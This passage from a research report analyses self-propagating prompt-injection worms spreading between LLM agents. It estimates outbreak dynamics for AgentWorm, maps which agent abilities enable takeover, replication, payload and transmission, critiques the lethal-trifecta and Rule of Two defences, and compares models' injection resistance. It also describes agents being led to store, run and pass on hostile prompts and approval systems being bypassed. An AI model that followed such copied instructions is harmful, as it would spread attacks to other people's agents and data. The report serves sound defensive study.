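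An attacker can improve the prompt's odds of survival by starting it in several places. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance that it dies out falls from 20% with one first host to less than 1% with three independent first hosts.

### AgentWorm's reproduction number

Zhang and colleagues estimate a reproduction number of 4.2 for AgentWorm on Minimax-M2.5 by multiplying its measured success rate of 0.84 by an assumed five contacts. The same assumption gives 2 on Kimi-K2.5, where the success rate is 0.40. They state that any value above 1 guarantees a growing outbreak, but the spread can still die out by chance. If each host has only one round in which to infect others, the table gives the chance of this as 11% on Kimi-K2.5 and about one in 10,000 on Minimax-M2.5.

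The estimate also leaves out asymptomatic carriers, which pass the prompt on without running the payload, because the rate of 0.84 counts only trials in which the payload ran. Spread depends on how often the target passes the prompt on, and using that frequency instead raises the estimate from 4.2 to 4.75 on Minimax-M2.5 and from 2 to 2.75 on Kimi-K2.5.

Other simplifications instead raise the estimated chance of survival. An infected agent in the experiment could spend up to 24 turns on one target, in a quiet channel with no people watching. The calculation assumes the same success with five agents in every round, as if a host could hold all those conversations at once. It also applies the single-hop rate to every generation, although the chains suggest that pasted instructions become less effective as they are passed on.

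The figure of 4.2 is for one round of interactions, but a host can keep infecting others until someone cleans it. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in a simulation of 40,000 agents. With five contacts per round, they project that 95% to 97% of agents would eventually be infected if owners cleaned 5% of hosts each round, and 37% to 58% if owners cleaned half. With one contact per round and the average success rate of 0.63, cleaning half would end the outbreak, so whether cleaning alone is enough depends on the assumed number of contacts.

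The projected speed is less clear. Zhang and colleagues write in one part of the paper that infection on Minimax-M2.5 becomes near-total in about five rounds, and in another that it reaches a near-stable level in seven or eight. Even if every infected host infected 4.2 new ones in each round, an outbreak starting from one host would take more than six rounds to reach 40,000 agents.

### When agents differ or run out

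Real systems contain different kinds of agents, so a single reproduction number can hide how they infect one another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers for two kinds of agents, well-connected ones and more isolated ones. A well-connected agent infects an average of 0.75 other well-connected agents and 0.40 isolated agents. An isolated agent infects an average of 0.55 well-connected agents and 0.45 other isolated agents.

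The two kinds of host can sustain the spread together, but neither could alone, because each infects fewer than one agent of its own kind on average. After a few generations, about 62% of new hosts are well connected, and the average host infects 1.092 others. An owner could bring this average below 1 by reducing infections between the two groups, even if some infections within each group continued.

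Even a prompt that spreads well above the threshold slows down as it runs out of agents to infect. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the reproduction number fell below 1 among agents infected later, when fewer uninfected agents remained, and total infections grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially. A reproduction number averaged over the whole outbreak would therefore underestimate how quickly the prompt spread at first.

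Drift can also end a spread before it runs out of targets. Suppose each host tries to pass the prompt to two agents, the first host's attempts succeed 90% of the time, and each generation's success rate is a fifth lower than the last. The average number of new hosts would be 1.8 in the first generation, then 2.6, 3.0, 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2. The prompt starts well above the threshold of one new host per existing host but falls below it in the fourth generation.

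If some altered copies worked better than the original, their hosts would infect more agents, and those versions would become more common even if most changes made the prompt weaker. A chain where each host passes the prompt to only one agent can't reveal this effect, because a better copy can't produce more descendants than a worse one.

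## Which agent abilities does each part depend on?

Whether a prompt spreads depends on both its wording and what its hosts can do. An agent can become a host only if it reads text from outside. If only people read its output, it can still become a host, but it can't infect another agent.

The table shows which abilities each part of the prompt depends on. "Necessary" means the part fails without the ability. "One way" means the part needs at least one of the abilities with this label in its column. "Helps" means the ability only makes the part more likely to work.

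| Ability of the agent | Takeover | Replication | Payload | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text or images from outside | Necessary | – | – | – |
| Treating what it reads as instructions | Necessary | – | – | – |
| Copying a long text accurately | – | One way | – | – |
| Sharing a link or package name | – | One way | – | – |
| Saving text that the software loads again | Helps | One way | Helps | Helps |
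| Access to private data | – | – | Some payloads | – |
| Running commands or using other tools | – | – | Some payloads | – |
| Sending messages that other agents read | – | – | Some payloads | One way |
| Writing to storage that other agents read | – | – | – | One way |
| Acting without human approval | – | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Takeover is the only part that depends on abilities nothing else can replace, but those abilities are hard to remove. An email assistant that can't read incoming mail is of little use, and developers have not found a way to make a model ignore every instruction in the mail it reads.

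Replication requires less ability from the model. A model that copies long texts badly can still pass on a link, and the surrounding software sometimes makes the copy, as in the image version of Morris II. A developer who blocks one way of copying therefore has to check the others.

No tool or type of data is common to all payloads. An advertisement needs only an agent that writes messages, while reconnaissance needs a tool that can inspect the computer. A payload can also combine the abilities of different agents. In Lee and Tiwari's experiment, one agent read the private records and another wrote the program that sent them out.

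Transmission also depends on the recipient, which needs both takeover abilities. For example, an attacker's web page could make an agent put false claims in a report it writes for its owner, but the prompt won't spread further unless another agent reads that report.

If an agent can save text, each new session gives a self-propagating prompt's payload and copying instruction another chance to run. The software may also later present the saved text with the operator's authority.

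Human approval reduces these chances only if people keep using it. Zhang and colleagues found 14 complaints on GitHub about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and downgraded the software to avoid them. Another reported that permanently approving one harmless command also approved the shell, which bypassed the whole system.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

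Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker's email can get such an agent to fetch its owner's data and send it out. Even loading an image can leak data, because the web address the agent requests can contain the stolen text.

Willison lists 14 products that had this problem between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. This protects the data but leaves the model just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions.

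The trifecta is about theft, and a prompt can copy itself without access to private data. Its host only has to read untrusted content and produce something that another agent reads. The attack by Zhou and colleagues, in which agents repeat a message until they stop doing their work, needs no private data. An agent with the full trifecta may also be unable to spread a prompt, for example if it can send data to a web server but can't reach another agent.

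Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harms other than theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises developers to give an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three in the same session, the agent should at least be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the words "change state" because they cover agents that do damage with their tools without stealing anything.

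Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email agent. A spam message tells the agent to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to prevent this, each of which removes one property, but none of them reliably prevents copying.

| Properties the agent keeps | Meta's change | How a prompt could still spread |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | The agent reads email only from trusted senders, such as close friends | A friend's agent is already a host |
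| A and B | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | A trusted recipient's agent reads the copy, or the person overlooks it |
| A and C | The agent has no access to sensitive data or systems | Copying needs neither |

The first two changes rely on trust between people, so they have the same weakness as a mail program's list of known senders, which still lets through mail from a friend whose computer is infected.

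The third change matters most for copying. Meta expects an injection to have "no meaningful impact" on an agent without access to anything sensitive, such as one in a test environment. This is reasonable for an isolated agent, but an agent in a group chat can pass the prompt to another agent that does have private data, and the harm then falls on somebody else.

Willison soon raised a related objection in a Hacker News discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, posting as simonw (2025). Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, but he wrote that it can still do harm without private data. He added that an exception for it would undermine the simplicity of the rule. He made the objection in general terms and did not mention copying.

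The rule also applies to one session at a time, but a prompt can persist between sessions. Suppose an agent without access to private data reads an attacker's web page in the morning and saves a note about it. In the afternoon, a new session gives the agent access to company systems but no outside input, and the software loads the note. Each session has only two of the three properties, yet the attacker's text has reached an agent that can read private data and act on it. Zha and Wang describe this sequence of write, read and action.

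A developer could prevent this by treating the note as untrustworthy input. The developers in Meta's coding agent example come close to this by filtering everything that enters the context window by author. But the agent wrote the note itself, so the filter would have to track where the agent got the information. Meta does not specify whether an agent's own memory counts as state or whether its notes can count as untrustworthy.

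These gaps don't make the rule wrong, because Meta presents it as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of an injection and explicitly leaves out some other problems, including the spread of spam. A rule against copying would also have to limit what an agent can send or save after reading outside text, as Zha and Wang's defence does.

### Evidence from removing abilities

The table of abilities comes partly from reasoning about how the attacks work. A stronger test is to remove one ability and repeat the attack.

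Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw's sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a separate container. Under normal settings, the rates for storing the prompt, running the payload and passing the prompt on were between 71% and 79%. With the sandbox, all three rates were zero.

The sandbox test consisted of five trials for each combination of four models, three routes and three payloads, or 180 in total. Five trials are far too few to measure the success rate of one combination, but none of the 180 succeeded, so the overall rate under these conditions is unlikely to be above about 2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that more trials would make no difference, because the container keeps the agent's changes away from the real file whatever the model does. They acknowledge that a flaw in the container could let an attack escape.

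Blocking shell commands had stopped every payload but barely reduced the spread. Together, these two tests are good evidence that AgentWorm needs to save text to spread but doesn't need to run commands.

However, the sandbox test measures only what happens after the first session. The researchers looked for the payload after a restart and tested transmission in a new channel, and by then the sandbox had discarded the edited file. In their sample conversation, a target without a sandbox ran the harmful command 37 seconds after receiving the message, before any restart. A sandboxed agent might do the same inside its container, and the test could miss this because it checks for a file on the host's disk.

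A sandboxed agent might also repeat the prompt while the original message is still in its context window, as happened when Zha and Wang turned off file writing. The sandbox therefore prevents a lasting infection but not necessarily a brief one. It also would not protect Ana, because her mail program stores the prompt without any action by the agent.

### What protected Hermes Agent?

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are less directly comparable because they differ in several ways. Hermes scans packages against more than 65 rules. It first loads only short descriptions of them, about 3,000 tokens in total, and loads their full text on demand.

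Zhang and colleagues ran 20 trials with each of three payloads on Hermes, all with Minimax-M2.5. The table compares these results with those from 150 trials with packages on OpenClaw, using the same model.

| Stage | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt stored | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Payload run | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Prompt passed on | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.57 |

(The paper's own comparison has lower figures for the three stages on OpenClaw because they pool all three routes. That is why its overall rate of 0.91 is higher than its rate of 0.89 for running the payload, which would otherwise be impossible.)

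With only 60 trials, the true overall rate on Hermes could be anywhere from about 44% to 68%, but even the top of this range is well below the rate on OpenClaw. The rates for the three payloads were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, and these differences of one to three trials out of 20 could easily be due to chance.

The scanner directly accounts for little of the reduction, because the rate of 0.57 comes from packages that the researchers had rewritten to pass the scanner. Rewriting may have made the packages less effective, but the experiment didn't test the new versions on OpenClaw.

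Loading packages on demand explains only some of the failures. In 14 of the 60 trials, the prompt was absent from storage, so the attack failed before on-demand loading could matter. In another 6, Hermes stored the prompt but the payload did not run, which is the failure that on-demand loading should cause.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Hermes's lower storage rate to the payload that fetches instructions, which made the agent more cautious. This leaves most of the difference unexplained, because Hermes stored the other two payloads in only 80% of trials, compared with 98% and 96% on OpenClaw. At 80% for all three payloads, Hermes's total would have risen only from 46 to 48 out of 60, whereas OpenClaw's rate would have given about 58.

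The results show that the attack can work on a second program, but not how much each protection contributes. A cleaner experiment would measure this by turning on-demand loading on and off within the same program, using the same package each time.

### Do stronger models make better hosts?

The model affects how often an attack succeeds, even when the agent program and its tools stay the same. AgentWorm's overall success rate ranged from 0.84 on Minimax-M2.5 to 0.40 on Kimi-K2.5, with 450 trials on each. Zhang and colleagues describe Minimax-M2.5 as the most compliant of the five models and Kimi-K2.5 as the most secure. They did not compare the models' general ability, so we can't tell from these results whether more capable models are better or worse hosts.

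A more capable model could be a better or worse host for a self-propagating prompt. If it writes tool commands more reliably, it should avoid the parsing errors that caused many of the failures on Minimax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. If it copies text more accurately, it would also spoil fewer copies of the prompt. GPT-4o was a better host than GPT-3.5 Turbo in Lee and Tiwari's older test. But a more capable model may also be better at recognising an attack.

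The prompt replicates only if the model complies with the attack and copies the prompt accurately, so the two rates multiply. Suppose an older model complies with 40% of attacks and copies accurately in 45% of those cases. Then 18% of attacks produce an accurate copy. If a newer model complies with only 4% of attacks but copies accurately in 90% of those cases, the rate falls to 3.6%, a fifth of the older model's.

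Agents' resistance is likely to matter more than further improvements in their copying, provided that it holds up against this kind of prompt. Better resistance can reduce compliance to almost nothing. Copying has less room to matter because its accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and copying a link takes very little skill.

More capable models aren't automatically more resistant to attacks. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a separate model that invents attacks. After training on GPT-Red's injections, GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks.

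The ranking of the three versions of GPT-5.6 also depends on the test. Sol, the most capable version, did worst in OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, where attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). But Sol did best of the three in a test by the security company Gray Swan.

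### How well do current models resist injection?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, includes more of Gray Swan's results. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety and abilities. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
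|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test of agents that use a web browser, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. That result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 3% in similar scenarios.

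The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model, Astra, also improved, resisting 99.79% of indirect injections compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, making it about 18 times lower. The tests used GPT-Red, an approach also used in Astra's training, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% are not comparable because the attacks and tasks differ. The companies' earlier reports were even harder to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 on four kinds of agent task and reported results for repeated attempts in several tests, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on one kind. Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since dropped the test it used for GPT-5.5 because recent models score too well on it.

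A low score on a fixed set of attacks can also give false confidence. Willison describes an October 2025 study of 12 published defences by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the 500 human participants in a competition defeated all 12. The study did not test the models in the table above, but it shows why results against adaptive attackers are more informative than results on a fixed set.

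Resistance also varies with the route. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists May 2026 results for LivePI, a test of indirect injection. In Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* (2026), the success rate of email attacks ranged from 2% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 20% on GPT-5.3-Codex. In Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* (2026), the success rate was 100% on all five models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The group-chat test was very small, and its attacks may have been easier to carry out. Still, a model's good score on email is weak evidence that it would resist a prompt in a group chat.

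### Why injection resistance is not a measure of spread

An injection test measures whether an attack makes an agent do something its user did not want. A self-propagating prompt must also produce a working copy, deliver it and take over the next agent. The success rate for a complete hop from one agent to the next could therefore be lower than the rate for injection.

Agents could follow copying instructions more often than injection tests suggest. Many of these tests use obviously harmful instructions, such as stealing data, while a copying instruction may look like routine setup. A model that refuses to send out passwords might agree to share a configuration template with a colleague. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmless ideas spread more widely than an ideology of AI supremacy.

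This is why Astra's rate of 0.21% can't simply serve as *p* in the formula *R* = *kp*. If it did, a host would need about 480 contacts for the prompt to sustain itself. That figure assumes that a copying request is exactly as difficult as the average attack in OpenAI's test, and that nothing else can go wrong during the hop.

The average also doesn't show how successes cluster. A rate of 0.2% could mean that every prompt works once in 500 attempts, or that one prompt in 500 always works. The second case is far worse because an attacker could test many prompts in private and release only the one that works. That prompt would then succeed on every host with the same model and a similar setup.

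Older results suggest that successful attacks cluster in certain cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so some cases must have been much harder for the attacker than others. But the attack varied between attempts, whereas a worm usually takes the same text to each new host, so these figures don't measure how well a single prompt would work across many agents.

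A direct test would put a self-propagating prompt into a group of agents running on a current model and count the complete hops. It would also need to include the models people use for their agents. Four of the five models in the AgentWorm experiment were among the ten most popular for OpenClaw on the model marketplace OpenRouter in March 2026. Together they processed more than 3 trillion tokens a month. Greater resistance in Opus 5 or Astra does not protect agents that run on these models. A prompt can keep spreading as long as enough vulnerable agents are in contact with one another.
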